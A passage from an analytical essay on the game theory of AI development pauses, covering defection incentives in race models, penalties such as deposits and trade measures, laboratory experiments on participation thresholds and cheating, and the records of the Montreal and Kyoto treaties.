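So far, the gain from defecting has been a steady 5 per round. In an AI race, it may include a prize large enough to make later cooperation irrelevant, such as lasting control of a market or a military advantage that no rival can match. Suppose that a party that defects gets 12 this round and has a probability p of winning a prize V in the next. Cooperation ends whether or not the defector wins, and nobody wins the prize while all five parties hold back. With δ at 0.9, staying is worth 70 and leaving is worth 12 + 0.9pV, so leaving is worth more once pV is above about 64. If a defector has an even chance of winning, V has to be above about 129, which is roughly 18 times the payoff from one round of cooperation.

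This temptation may grow late in a race. A month of secret work could decide the outcome when a company is a few months from the goal, but it hardly changes the company's chances when the goal is years away. A fixed end date has a similar effect because it leaves less cooperation to lose. If a pause has three rounds left and nobody expects any benefit from it afterward, staying is worth about 19, so a member gains by leaving once pV is above about 8.

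*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a repeated race between two countries that ends when one develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In every round, each country either keeps a baseline pace or accelerates. Both earn interim returns until AGI arrives. If either country is accelerating when it arrives, both bear a cost from the added risk. Under the strategy that sustains cooperation, both countries accelerate permanently once either has accelerated.

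If AGI is very unlikely to arrive in any given round, cooperation lasts as long as both countries earn more per round at the baseline pace than in a race. As arrival becomes more likely, the advantage of being first matters more. Suppose that if AGI arrives this round, accelerating alone adds 10 to a country's expected prize, and the shared cost is 4. In rounds without AGI, each country earns 2 if both keep the baseline pace, 1 if both accelerate, and 3 if it accelerates alone. The condition for cooperation holds easily when AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, but fails at 50 percent. With these payoffs, an agreement that was self-enforcing for years could stop being self-enforcing just as the technology became most dangerous.

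### Two arguments that an AI treaty could last

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, model a treaty between two major powers. These guarantees are proposed devices on AI chips that would let other parties verify or restrict how the chips are used. The model gives continued cooperation a value of 1, and gives both catastrophe and losing the race a value of 0. U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the probability that the first state to defect would win the race. Cooperation is stable when

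U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

They suggest a U(W) of at most 1.5, on the view that states gain only moderately from dominating others, and a P(doom) of at least 10 percent. With those values, defecting is worthwhile only if the defector's chance of winning is above 74 percent. Fast detection should keep that chance closer to one half, because the other side would resume development soon after the breach. If P(doom) is high enough, even certain victory isn't worth defecting for. (The report gives this level as 1/U(W), but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third when U(W) is 1.5.)

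The same inequality applies to a leading state deciding whether to join, but the leader has a better chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie argue that a leader with an 80 percent chance might still join under plausible values. However, if winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, racing is worth 1.08 to this leader, slightly more than the treaty's 1. The leader would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if the laggard offered concessions that raised the treaty's value to the leader above 1.08.

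The treaty's design also affects P(W | D). If the devices only report violations, each side keeps a large stock of chips that it could quickly turn to forbidden work, so the treaty's collapse could start a very fast race. If the devices block forbidden work, a state that finds a way around them could gain a bigger lead, because its rival's chips would still be blocked.

Several of the model's assumptions favor stability. It treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction, which makes racing less attractive than it would be to a state willing to accept second place. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the defector's chance of winning must stay below 61 percent, rather than 74 percent, for the treaty to hold. The model also has the treaty collapse after any detected breach, although real violations range from a refused inspection to a secret data center. Aarne and Petrie think a defector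 might rebuild trust after a small breach by accepting unusually intrusive inspections.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating under the assumptions commonly used to justify it, which are that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and aware of this. This case for restraint doesn't depend on exact probabilities. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centers before the project is finished. A system that can defeat a superpower's military also threatens the state that built it if that state loses control. Even if the builders keep control, a few people would hold overwhelming power over their own country, which could end the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

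If both governments accept this argument, they are in an assurance game. One could commit to restraint on condition that the other does too, though the paper doubts that any realistic promise could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. It relies more on verification, which doesn't have to be perfect when joint restraint is worth much more than a race. In the payoffs its prose describes, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the rival will do the same.

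### A leader who doubts the danger

Both arguments depend on how dangerous each government or company believes the race to be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, calculates how likely a party must think catastrophe is before it would keep to a mutual pause. Suppose the pause is worth 0, a party that builds alone gets W if its system stays under control, and everyone loses D if it doesn't. A party whose rival has paused will also pause if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent.

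A leader could accept the nine-to-one ratio, put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, and expect to gain half of W by building while its rival is paused. For this leader, the agreement is a prisoner's dilemma, even if its rival sees an assurance game. A leader that also expects to win an open race might prefer racing to a mutual pause, and would then have no reason to sign.

Aarne and Petrie's model leads to a similar conclusion. If a leader has an 80 percent chance of winning and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent, racing is worth 1.19 to it when U(W), the value of winning, is 1.5, and 1.58 when U(W) is 2. Faster detection would lower the leader's chance of winning, which might persuade it to stay, but it would still need a reason to join.

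The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is weaker for a leader that expects to control its system and doesn't believe its rivals would risk war to stop it. The paper gives an example in which racing looks rational. The United States believes there is a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement would have to convince it that the chance of China building was below 10 percent. If the United States put the chance of losing control at 2 percent, the chance of China building would have to be below 2 percent, which is much harder for inspectors to establish.

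In one model, though, the leader is more likely to stay. Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad losing control must be for each of two states to keep to a mutual pause. In one case, the winner takes everything, the leader would have a 90 percent chance of winning if both paused, uncertainty about the technology is moderate, and racing carries the model's 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The leader then prefers to keep pausing however little harm losing control would do. The laggard keeps pausing only if losing control would be at least 2.2 times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

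The two models give different results for the leader because they make different assumptions about the prize. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states that pause can still reach superintelligence safely, and the leader expects to get there first. In Aarne and Petrie's, cooperation preserves the balance of power, so the leader gives up its chance to dominate. A pause that keeps the current ranking should therefore appeal more to leaders, but it gives those behind more reason to cheat.

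### How a pause weakens over time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies how long a pause between two rival countries can last when chips keep accumulating. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, the two countries race, so the pause has a participation threshold of two. Once both have joined, either can secretly resume development, and the other can restart its own program if it finds out in time.

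The follower begins six months behind. It makes most of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to absorb as the gap closes, so it would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret program would catch up faster if it started later. It would take 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it started after two years, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

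Gan assumes that cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1.0, and a successful secret advance 3.2. With these values, a country expects to gain no more from cheating than from cooperating if the chance of being caught in time is at least about 32 percent. As the time available to respond shrinks, inspectors have to find violations faster, and monitoring costs more. The countries will pay no more for monitoring than the 1.5 they each gain by cooperating instead of racing. In this example, the cost exceeds that limit after 18.9 months.

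The pause is harder to sustain when the countries are more alike. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring the follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which would be too expensive even at the start.

In the model, more fear of the technology doesn't always make an agreement more stable, because it can make the threat to end the agreement less credible. A country that discovers a breach will restart only if the strategic ground it recovers is worth the additional danger and expense. In a scenario where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather wait than join the race, so its threat doesn't deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is then possible until month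 10.4. In a scenario where the chance of catastrophe is 28 percent, the threat works from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the pause fails almost at once.

These dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. Gan also assumes that overtaking the leader during the pause is decisive, although in the model's main scenario the leader would still reach the final stage of development first. The model's explanation of why the pause weakens is more useful because it doesn't depend on these numbers. Root (2026) also models a race over time in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, and suggests that cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

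### Making it costlier to leave

A penalty can keep members in only if it outweighs what a leaver gains and the others are willing to impose it. Dissolving the five-party agreement would outweigh the leaver's gain, but the others would not be willing to do it. If restraint comes in degrees, the other four could instead reduce theirs by slightly more than five twelfths. The leaver would then get just under 7, so it would do better to stay, while the four would still get about 2.3 each. This *partial penalty* is a more believable threat than full dissolution, but each of the four would still lose about 1.7 per round compared with doing nothing.

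*Trade measures* can hurt a party that leaves without reducing the restraint that protects everyone else. Suppose each member can impose a loss of 1.5 on any outsider by refusing to sell to it, while losing little itself. If four parties are inside, the fifth would lose 6 and gain only 5 by staying out, so it stays in. If only three are inside, an outsider loses 4.5, which is less than the 5 it gains, so the measure no longer works. Trade measures therefore work well with a high participation threshold, which brings all five in together instead of leaving the first few to impose weak penalties. The IPCC reports that many observers credit trade provisions, along with financial aid, for the near-universal membership of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. For AI, members could refuse to sell advanced chips to a country or company that left, though this would do little immediate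 harm to one that had stockpiled them.

With a *deposit*, the members don't have to give anything up to punish a breach, because a neutral holder already has the money. In a single round, a deposit above 5 is enough to deter leaving. If the pause lasts ten rounds and the other four would carry on without the leaver, leaving at the start gains about 33 at a δ of 0.9, so each party would have to deposit at least that much, with interest paid on it. The gain from leaving falls to 5 by the last round, so the holder could return the rest of the deposit along the way. A member must forfeit its deposit for leaving lawfully as well as for cheating, or it could give notice and get the money back. If the other members receive the forfeited money, they have a reason to accuse one another falsely.

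The parties could also *stage* their obligations, starting each step only after everyone has completed the previous one. If the five divide their restraint into five equal steps, a party that cheats on one gains 1 instead of 5 before the others can respond. This helps parties that are willing to cooperate but unsure of one another. It doesn't solve the credibility problem, because the other four would still gain 0.8 each by taking the next step without the party that cheated. Staging works better if a deposit is at stake in every step.

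None of these penalties is likely to outweigh a prize that would let the winner ignore them. A state that expected to dominate its rivals would have little reason to fear trade restrictions, and no company could post a deposit comparable to the value of controlling superintelligence. Members would do better to reduce the chance that a defector wins. In the five-party example with a prize of 1,000, a member gains by staying only if that chance is below about 6 percent.

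Faster detection and response both reduce the gain from leaving. In Gan's example, a two-month delay in responding shortens the period in which cooperation is possible from 18.9 months to 10.9, while halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. Members can also make staying more valuable. If both countries commit to the same safety research during the pause and can verify each other's work, the period extends to 25.5 months. For a longer pause, Gan suggests requiring faster responses as time goes on or scheduling an earlier restart. For instance, the parties could agree to a first pause of a year and extend it only if their inspectors could still detect a secret program in time.

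## Laboratory experiments on thresholds and defection

Most of the models so far assume that each party cares only about its own payoff and works out what the others will do. To test this, researchers have put people in similar games and paid them according to the results. Some players turned down agreements that would have earned them money, apparently because others would have gained more. Others joined and then cheated, even though cheating lost them money on average.

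### When players choose their own threshold

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, put 72 people into groups of six that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, a player started with 10 and could spend it on one unit of a shared good. In the basic version, every unit paid 4.5 to each of the six players. A player who contributed alone lost 5.5, but if everyone contributed, each earned 27, compared with 10 if no one did.

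Every round began with a vote on a threshold from one to six. The players had 60 seconds, could see one another's votes and could change their own until time ran out. The number with the most votes became the threshold. Each player then had another 60 seconds to join or refuse, and this choice was final. A running count showed how many had joined, refused or not yet decided, so players could tell when their own refusal would prevent the agreement from taking effect. If enough players joined, the software made every member contribute, and otherwise nobody contributed.

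The researchers compared this game with one in which only the first three contributions produced a payoff and the rest were wasted.

| Outcome | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | 10 | 60 |
| Three members | 13.5 | 23.5 | 111 |
| Six members | 13.5 | – | 81 |

A member earns the same in an agreement of three as in an agreement of six. Requiring all six to join therefore makes no member better off, and the three players who could have stayed out each earn 10 less.

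The thresholds worked well when all six contributions were useful. Groups chose a threshold of six in 72 percent of rounds, and all six members then joined 95 percent of the time. An agreement formed in 85 percent of all rounds, including those with lower thresholds. Groups earned about 80 percent of the possible gain over having no agreement.

When only three contributions were useful, an agreement formed in 47.5 percent of rounds, and groups earned about 32 percent of the possible gain. Groups chose a threshold of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but the agreement failed in 31 of those. In 29 of those failures, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for a threshold of three or more. Groups chose a threshold of six in 31 other rounds, even though three of the six contributions would be wasted. All six players joined in 22 of those rounds.

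A player who blocked a three-member agreement gave up 3.5 and reduced the payoff of each of the three outsiders by 13.5. McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal payoffs, using the formula from Gerber and colleagues' model. In a three-member agreement, a member earns 10 less than three of the other five players, so the average gap is 6. A player who weights that gap above about 0.58 would prefer no agreement. With six members there is no gap, which would explain why some groups preferred the wasteful six-member threshold.

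The formula also explains why, in 18 of the blocked rounds, the player who refused to be the third member had voted for a threshold of three. Someone who dislikes being worse off than others may welcome a three-member agreement among other players but prefer no agreement to joining one.

Because the groups stayed together, a player might also have refused to join in one round to pressure the others into joining in the next. The 2015 published version, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, still found that players often deliberately blocked profitable agreements when only some of them needed to join. The researchers had reshuffled the groups between rounds, which makes such bargaining a less likely explanation.

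In half of the 2011 sessions, three players in each group earned 5 from each useful contribution and the other three earned 4. Agreements formed slightly less often in these sessions than when everyone earned 4.5. The rate was 82 percent of rounds instead of 88 when all six contributions were useful, and 45 percent instead of 50 when only three were. Neither difference was statistically significant. Modest differences in what players stood to gain therefore seem to have done little to prevent agreements, although every player still gained from an agreement at the efficient size.

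The experiment had no version without a threshold, so it can't show directly how much the threshold helped. The researchers note that groups earned 87.5 percent of the maximum when all six contributions were useful, while groups in three earlier experiments with similar incentives but no minimum membership rule earned 60.5, 22 and 57.9 percent. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

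### The rush to stay out

If an agreement among ten players needs at least six members to take effect, the first four to refuse can free-ride. The other six must then either join or get nothing from the agreement. In theory, players should therefore hurry to refuse. McEvoy tested this in *Not It* (2010) with groups of ten who could decide in any order and see a running count of the decisions. The software reshuffled the groups after every round.

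Each contribution paid each of the ten players 3, and everyone got 8 if no agreement formed. Contributing cost 7 in one version, which had a threshold of three members, and about 15 in the other, which had a threshold of six. Each threshold was the smallest number of members that would leave them better off than no agreement.

| | Threshold of three | Threshold of six |
|---|---|---|
| Member's payoff when the threshold is just met | 10 | 11 |
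| Outsider's payoff when the threshold is just met | 17 | 26 |
| Rounds in which an agreement formed | 96% | 62% |
| Agreements with exactly the required number | 30% | 88% |
| Agreements completed by the last player to decide | 4% | 41% |

With the threshold of three, most of the players who decided early joined, while those who wanted to free-ride waited to see whether others would join. Most agreements ended up with more members than they needed. With the threshold of six, at least half of the players in each of the first four positions refused, and few agreements had more members than they needed. Even so, players followed the exact sequence that theory predicts in only 4 of 52 rounds, and never with the threshold of three.

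McEvoy also found that, when the threshold was six, players who could still free-ride were more likely to join if more people had already joined. Some people apparently cooperate because others do, even when they would earn more by staying out. An organizer could therefore encourage others to join by announcing early signatures, an effect the standard models would not predict.

The experiment does not show why fewer agreements formed with the higher threshold. Six members may be harder to assemble than three. Players may also have blocked agreements to punish free riders, whose advantage over members rose from 7 to 15. But under the inequality formula, a player would need to put a weight of about 0.37 on inequality to reject the three-member agreement and about 0.44 to reject the six-member one, which should make members slightly more willing to accept the larger agreement. The number of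 refusals needed to block an agreement probably matters more, since eight of the ten players must refuse to defeat a threshold of three, but only five to defeat a threshold of six.

### When members can cheat after joining

In both of these experiments, members could not break their promise because the software contributed for them. In *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) let members break it. Their 160 students played 13 rounds in groups of ten, and the software reshuffled the groups after every round.

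As before, each contribution paid 3 to everyone. Contributing cost 7, and the software also deducted about 8 from each member's earnings to help pay for an enforcer. Once an agreement had formed, each member privately chose whether to contribute. The enforcer checked each member with a probability of 80 percent and imposed a fine of 6 on anyone it caught not contributing.

A member who cheated saved the 7 but lost the 3 they would have earned from their own contribution, a gain of 4 before any fine. The expected fine was 80 percent of 6, or 4.8, so cheating lost 0.8 on average. A player who cared only about average earnings would therefore comply, but about three in ten members cheated.

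| Rule | Rounds in which an agreement formed | Average members when it formed | Members who complied | Average contributions per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of three, automatic compliance | 96.2% | 4.26 | All | 4.10 |
| Threshold of six, automatic compliance | 61.5% | 6.19 | All | 3.81 |
| Threshold of six, cheating possible | 53.8% | 6.68 | 68.4% | 2.46 |
| Threshold of ten, cheating possible | 88.5% | 10 | 71.3% | 6.31 |

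(The two versions with automatic compliance have the same payoffs and results as those in *Not It*, so the two papers probably draw on the same sessions and should count as one piece of evidence.)

Membership cost about 15 in both versions with a threshold of six, so comparing them shows the effect of letting members cheat. The rate at which agreements formed did not differ significantly, but average contributions fell 35 percent, from 3.81 to 2.46 per round, when members could cheat.

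The researchers call the cheating a puzzle. Part of the explanation may be that the penalty only slightly outweighed the gain from cheating. With ten experimental dollars worth one US dollar, a member who cheated gained 40 cents if the enforcer missed it and lost 20 cents if the enforcer caught it. That could attract players who mildly enjoyed gambling, or who felt that the chance of a check was below two in three, although they had been told it was 80 percent. The researchers suggest stricter enforcement than theory calls for. By the same reasoning, a deposit that only just covers the gain from leaving may be too small.

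Cheating was also very damaging because a threshold of six left no margin for it. If all six members contribute, each gets 10.9. If one cheats, the five who comply get 7.9 each, slightly less than the 8 they would have had without an agreement. In practice, when an agreement formed, members who complied earned 7.67 on average, while outsiders earned about 21. The difference between 7.67 and 8 was not statistically significant, so complying members did about as well on average as they would have without an agreement.

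Raising the threshold to ten made a large difference, although any one player could then block the agreement. It formed in 88.5 percent of rounds, and average contributions rose to 6.31. The share of members who complied hardly changed, at 71.3 percent, so there is no sign that requiring everyone to join made people more honest. But the agreement could better withstand cheating, because as many as four of the ten members can cheat and the rest still come out ahead. Those who complied earned 15.46 on average.

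This suggests that a threshold should be higher than the smallest number that makes a commitment worthwhile. If joint testing benefits AI developers only when at least three do it, an agreement that starts with exactly three could stop being worthwhile as soon as one cheats. A threshold of four or five would allow for one or two defections, provided the extra developers are willing to join.

The experiments suggest that a threshold in the middle is the hardest to meet. Agreements formed almost every time when three of ten players had to join, because many could refuse without blocking them. They also usually formed when all players in a group of six or ten had to join, because nobody could free-ride. They failed much more often when six of ten or three of six had to join, because fairly few refusals could block the agreement and players could still compete to free-ride or resent others for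 doing so. The payoffs also varied between the games, so this pattern is only a hypothesis worth testing.

Players can also do some of the enforcement themselves. In an experiment by McEvoy (2012), both joining and complying were voluntary, and members and outsiders could pay to punish one another. When punishment was purely voluntary, outsiders were as likely as members to punish a member who cheated. Outsiders lose when a member cheats, so they have a reason to deter it, but it's still surprising that people who had refused to contribute would pay to punish someone who had promised to. They punished cheating to the same extent whether or not the members could credibly enforce the agreement themselves. A state or company that stays outside a real commitment might therefore still be willing to help expose a violation.

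### Personal conditions and uniform commitments

A group can also let each participant set its own threshold instead of using a common one. In the scheme of Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), each player chooses a number and offers to contribute if at least that many players contribute in total. In the five-party example from earlier sections, where k members get 3k − 8 each, a party that chooses three can't lose, because it gets at least 1 if it contributes and at least 0 if it doesn't. The researchers call such an offer "unexploitable".

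*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extends this to amounts. A player offers to contribute x units if the group contributes y units in total, and players can revise their offers between rounds. The theory predicts that players who always switch to safe offers that improve their payoffs will eventually reach a *Pareto efficient* outcome, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the laboratory, when players had complete information, almost 80 percent of outcomes were Pareto efficient. Players also contributed significantly more than they did under a voluntary scheme without conditions.

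An agreement can be Pareto efficient without full participation. In the five-party example, an agreement with three members and two free riders qualifies, because moving to four or five members would leave at least one of those free riders worse off, even though the group as a whole would gain more if everyone joined. The 80 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often everyone contributed, and it isn't comparable with the formation rates for full participation in the other experiments.

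Personal conditions would let a cautious party and a bold one sign the same document without first agreeing on a threshold. They could also keep some parties bound when another leaves. Suppose four of the five parties set their thresholds at three contributors, the fifth sets its at five, and all of them are contributing. If one of the four leaves, the fifth may stop too because its condition is no longer met, but the remaining three are still bound. With a single threshold of five and a release clause, the same departure would free everyone. Personal conditions therefore help the commitment survive a departure, but they also make leaving more attractive. The party that leaves gets 9 instead of 7, whereas it would get 0 if the whole agreement ended and nobody revived it.

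The scheme still depends on participants keeping their offers once others have met the conditions. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026), which is marked as very preliminary, extends the theory to a much broader class of dilemmas in which no central authority can enforce an agreement. The scheme replaces that agreement with binding unilateral commitments. Rival states or companies would still need some way to make those commitments binding.

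Whether a negotiation succeeds may also depend on what the parties negotiate about. *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) compared three kinds of negotiation. A later study, *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, describes the experiment. Four players with different payoffs used a computer network to negotiate a binding contract on their contributions. The instructions never mentioned climate change, and the researchers paid the players according to their decisions.

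In one version, the players negotiated individual commitments, as countries did for the Paris Agreement. In another, they negotiated a complex common commitment, like the one in the Kyoto Protocol. In the third, they negotiated a uniform minimum contribution, similar to a minimum carbon price. The uniform minimum produced significantly and substantially more cooperation than either of the others.

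The five-party example shows one reason this might happen. A party that raises only its own promise by one unit gives up 8 and gets back 3. If it proposes that all five do one unit more and the others accept, it still gives up 8 but gets back 15. A complex commitment may weaken this incentive to propose more for everyone, because each party can argue that it should do a smaller share of the work.

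A uniform commitment can also have a participation threshold. For example, five AI developers could negotiate a single minimum standard for testing instead of five separate promises, and start it only when all five have signed. The experiment supports negotiating a single standard, but its contracts were binding, so it doesn't show whether members would keep to the standard later.

### What the laboratory leaves out

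In the compliance experiment, players earned $23 on average for a whole session. A player who blocked a six-member agreement gave up about 29 cents, so refusing an unfair deal cost little. A government might accept unequal terms more readily if refusing cost it billions, although it might also resent them more if a rival gained billions. The temptation to cheat was also small, since a member could gain at most 40 cents by cheating in a single round. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would act if it believed a few months of secret work could win it a market or a war.

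The players also knew what they could earn. In the ten-player experiments, a table on the screen showed the earnings from every possible outcome. AI developers and governments would have to guess how much a pause would improve safety. In the versions that required everyone to join, full participation also left every player better off if members complied, so the high success rates for unanimous agreements may not generalize to cases in which one party expects to lose.

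In most of these experiments, members complied automatically. The compliance experiment is the main exception, but even there the enforcer never made a mistake and always collected the fine, and the expected penalty exceeded the gain from cheating. Members could not leave once the agreement had started, and no clause released the others if one defected. Because groups were reshuffled after each round, members who discovered cheating had no lasting partnership to end. Cooperation may have declined over time. With a threshold of six and cheating possible, average contributions fell between the first four rounds and the last four, though the drop narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. Thirteen short rounds with changing partners can't show whether an agreement would survive years in which three members in ten were cheating.

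The evidence also comes from few participants and researchers. The 2011 study of voting on thresholds had only three groups in each of its four versions, so its percentages come from repeated choices by the same 12 groups. McEvoy worked on all the threshold experiments described here, often with the same co-authors and similar software. More independent replications would make the results on blocking and cheating more convincing.

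Students may also behave differently from people who manage a shared resource for a living. *The endogenous formation of common pool resource coalitions* (Chávez, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) compared students with fishers in a game where players could form groups to limit their harvest and pay for monitoring. The fishers often paid for monitoring, which reduced poaching, and members of their groups generally earned more. The students formed groups less often and seldom paid for monitoring, even when it was profitable. On average, student members did no better than they would have without harvest limits. Experiments with students may therefore understate how well experienced parties would police an agreement, though it's hard to say whether an AI company under competitive pressure would behave more like the fishers or the students.

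## The record of treaties with thresholds and release clauses

Commitments come under much more pressure in treaties than in experiments, because a government may save billions by leaving a treaty, or may believe that its survival depends on leaving. States have used thresholds and release clauses since at least 1899, so treaties can also show what happens years after activation. They are harder to compare than experiments, because their members and stakes differ and chance affects their outcomes.

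### What the statistics measure

*Reaching for the Threshold* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2025) deals with the joining stage. A state may hold back if it is unsure whether others will cooperate, and the paper presents minimum participation rules as a way to make ratification easier despite this doubt. It classes them as provision-point mechanisms, the economists' term for schemes that supply a shared good only once contributions reach a set level.

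A state can ratify a treaty, however, and still not comply with it. A threshold makes early ratification safe, which may bring in more states but also make each ratification weaker evidence that the state will keep its promise. To find out whether thresholds make commitments last, researchers would have to compare what members do after activation, allowing for how much each treaty requires.

Other terms of a treaty also affect how many states ratify it. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, which covers more than 200 treaties, finds that specific obligations reduce ratification slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Monitoring and enforcement have no significant effect either, while offers of assistance raise ratification substantially. However, an analysis of 160 countries and 220 environmental agreements found that states are less likely to ratify treaties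 with specific obligations and clear enforcement. If enforcement doesn't deter states, negotiators could add inspections to a treaty without preventing it from reaching its threshold.

Ohio State University's Mershon Center describes research by Cranmer and colleagues on environmental treaties, in which one country's ratification encouraged another's much more often than it discouraged it. Some players in McEvoy's ten-person experiment also joined more readily when others already had. However, countries were less likely to ratify a treaty that others on their own continent had ratified. This looks like free riding, since neighbors may benefit most from each other's restraint.

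A treaty may change what states do before it binds them. *Before ratification* argues that a state that expects to benefit may adjust its policies early to please the people in a partner country who could block ratification there. Researchers who look only for changes after ratification would then underestimate the treaty's effect.

### Four thresholds and two release clauses

The table gives the main terms of six treaties. The time to activation is measured from the date negotiators adopted the treaty or opened it for signature.

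| Treaty | Threshold | Time to activation | Exit rule | What happened when leaving or cheating paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 11 ratifications, covering two thirds of 1986 consumption | 15 months | A year's notice, after four years | Nobody left, but some producers cheated |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 55 parties, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide | 7 years 2 months | A year's notice, after three years | Canada left and paid no penalty |
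| Nuclear test ban (1996) | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | Six months' notice, if supreme interests are at risk | Russia revoked its ratification |
| Mine-ban convention (1997) | Any 40 states | 17 months | Six months' notice, but no exit during armed conflict | Five states left |
| Hague Convention on land war (1907) | Every belligerent in a given war | Separate for each war | The rules lapse if any belligerent is a non-member | Armies broke the rules with or without a release |
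| Second London Naval Treaty (1936) | All signatories | 16 months | Members may exceed the limits to match an outsider | Members raised the limit on battleships |

### The ozone treaty and its trade bans

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments adopted it in September 1987. It needed 11 ratifications to take effect on January 1, 1989, from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. It met that threshold in time. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and none has left.

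The consumption requirement mattered more than the required number of countries, because eleven small countries could have met the latter while the main users carried on as before. But neither requirement explains why the members stayed, because the treaty would have remained in force after 1989 if any one of them had left.

The trade measures are a better explanation. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Treaty Series, 1990) required members to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year of its taking effect. From 1993, developing-country members could not export the chemicals to non-members, and other members could no longer subtract such exports from their own consumption, so every ton they sold to a non-member used up a ton of their allowance. Members also had to ban imports of listed products that contained the chemicals, and to study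 whether they could restrict products made with them.

A non-member could avoid the import bans if a meeting of the members found that it complied fully with the treaty's limits and had supplied the data to prove it. A non-member therefore had to accept the same limits as a member to keep access to members' markets, so it had little to gain by staying out. The consumption threshold made the bans stronger from the start, because members with two thirds of world consumption closed their markets together. In the five-party example too, trade measures worked only when most parties had already joined.

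The treaty also gave poorer countries reasons to join. A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay its cuts by ten years. Members promised to help such countries find substitutes, and in 1990 they agreed to set up a fund to pay for the change.

Members could not easily weaken the rules after joining. From mid-1998, they had to cut their consumption of the main CFCs to half its 1986 level, unless two thirds of the members voting, together accounting for at least two thirds of all members' consumption, decided otherwise. Tightening the limits also took two thirds of those voting, but they had to account for only at least half of consumption. The new limits bound every member, including those that had voted against them. A government that disliked the limits could accept them or leave and face the trade bans.

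The Montreal Protocol may still be an easy case, because the United States may not have faced a prisoner's dilemma. The US government estimated that cutting CFCs would leave the country better off even if no other country did so, largely by preventing skin cancers. Chemical companies also developed substitutes fairly quickly.

Where countries did gain from cheating, the other members of the Montreal Protocol responded slowly, but the treaty survived. When it took effect, members had not agreed on a procedure for non-compliance, which Article 8 left to their first meeting. In the mid-1990s, Russia and several other former Soviet states reported that they would miss the deadline for phasing out CFCs. The members restricted Russia's CFC exports, and donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000.

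A later breach took longer to find. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the reports. The ozone treaty survived a delay of about five years, probably because the violators were manufacturers looking for a cheaper way to make foam. If a secret AI project went undetected for that long, any response might be useless.

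### Kyoto and the price of the last ratification

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Almost a hundred states signed, but ratifications came slowly, as *Delayed Ratification* (2011) recounts, and the treaty did not take effect until 2005.

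The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the industrialized countries that ratified it accounted for at least 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. At first, no country could block it alone, because even without the United States, which had the largest share at 36.1 percent, the others had 63.9 percent. President George W. Bush's rejection of the treaty in 2001 gave Russia a veto, because without Russia's 17.4 percent the remaining countries could reach only 46.5 percent. Australia's refusal to ratify gave Japan a veto as well. Japan had just 8.5 percent, but without it the remaining countries would have had about 53 percent.

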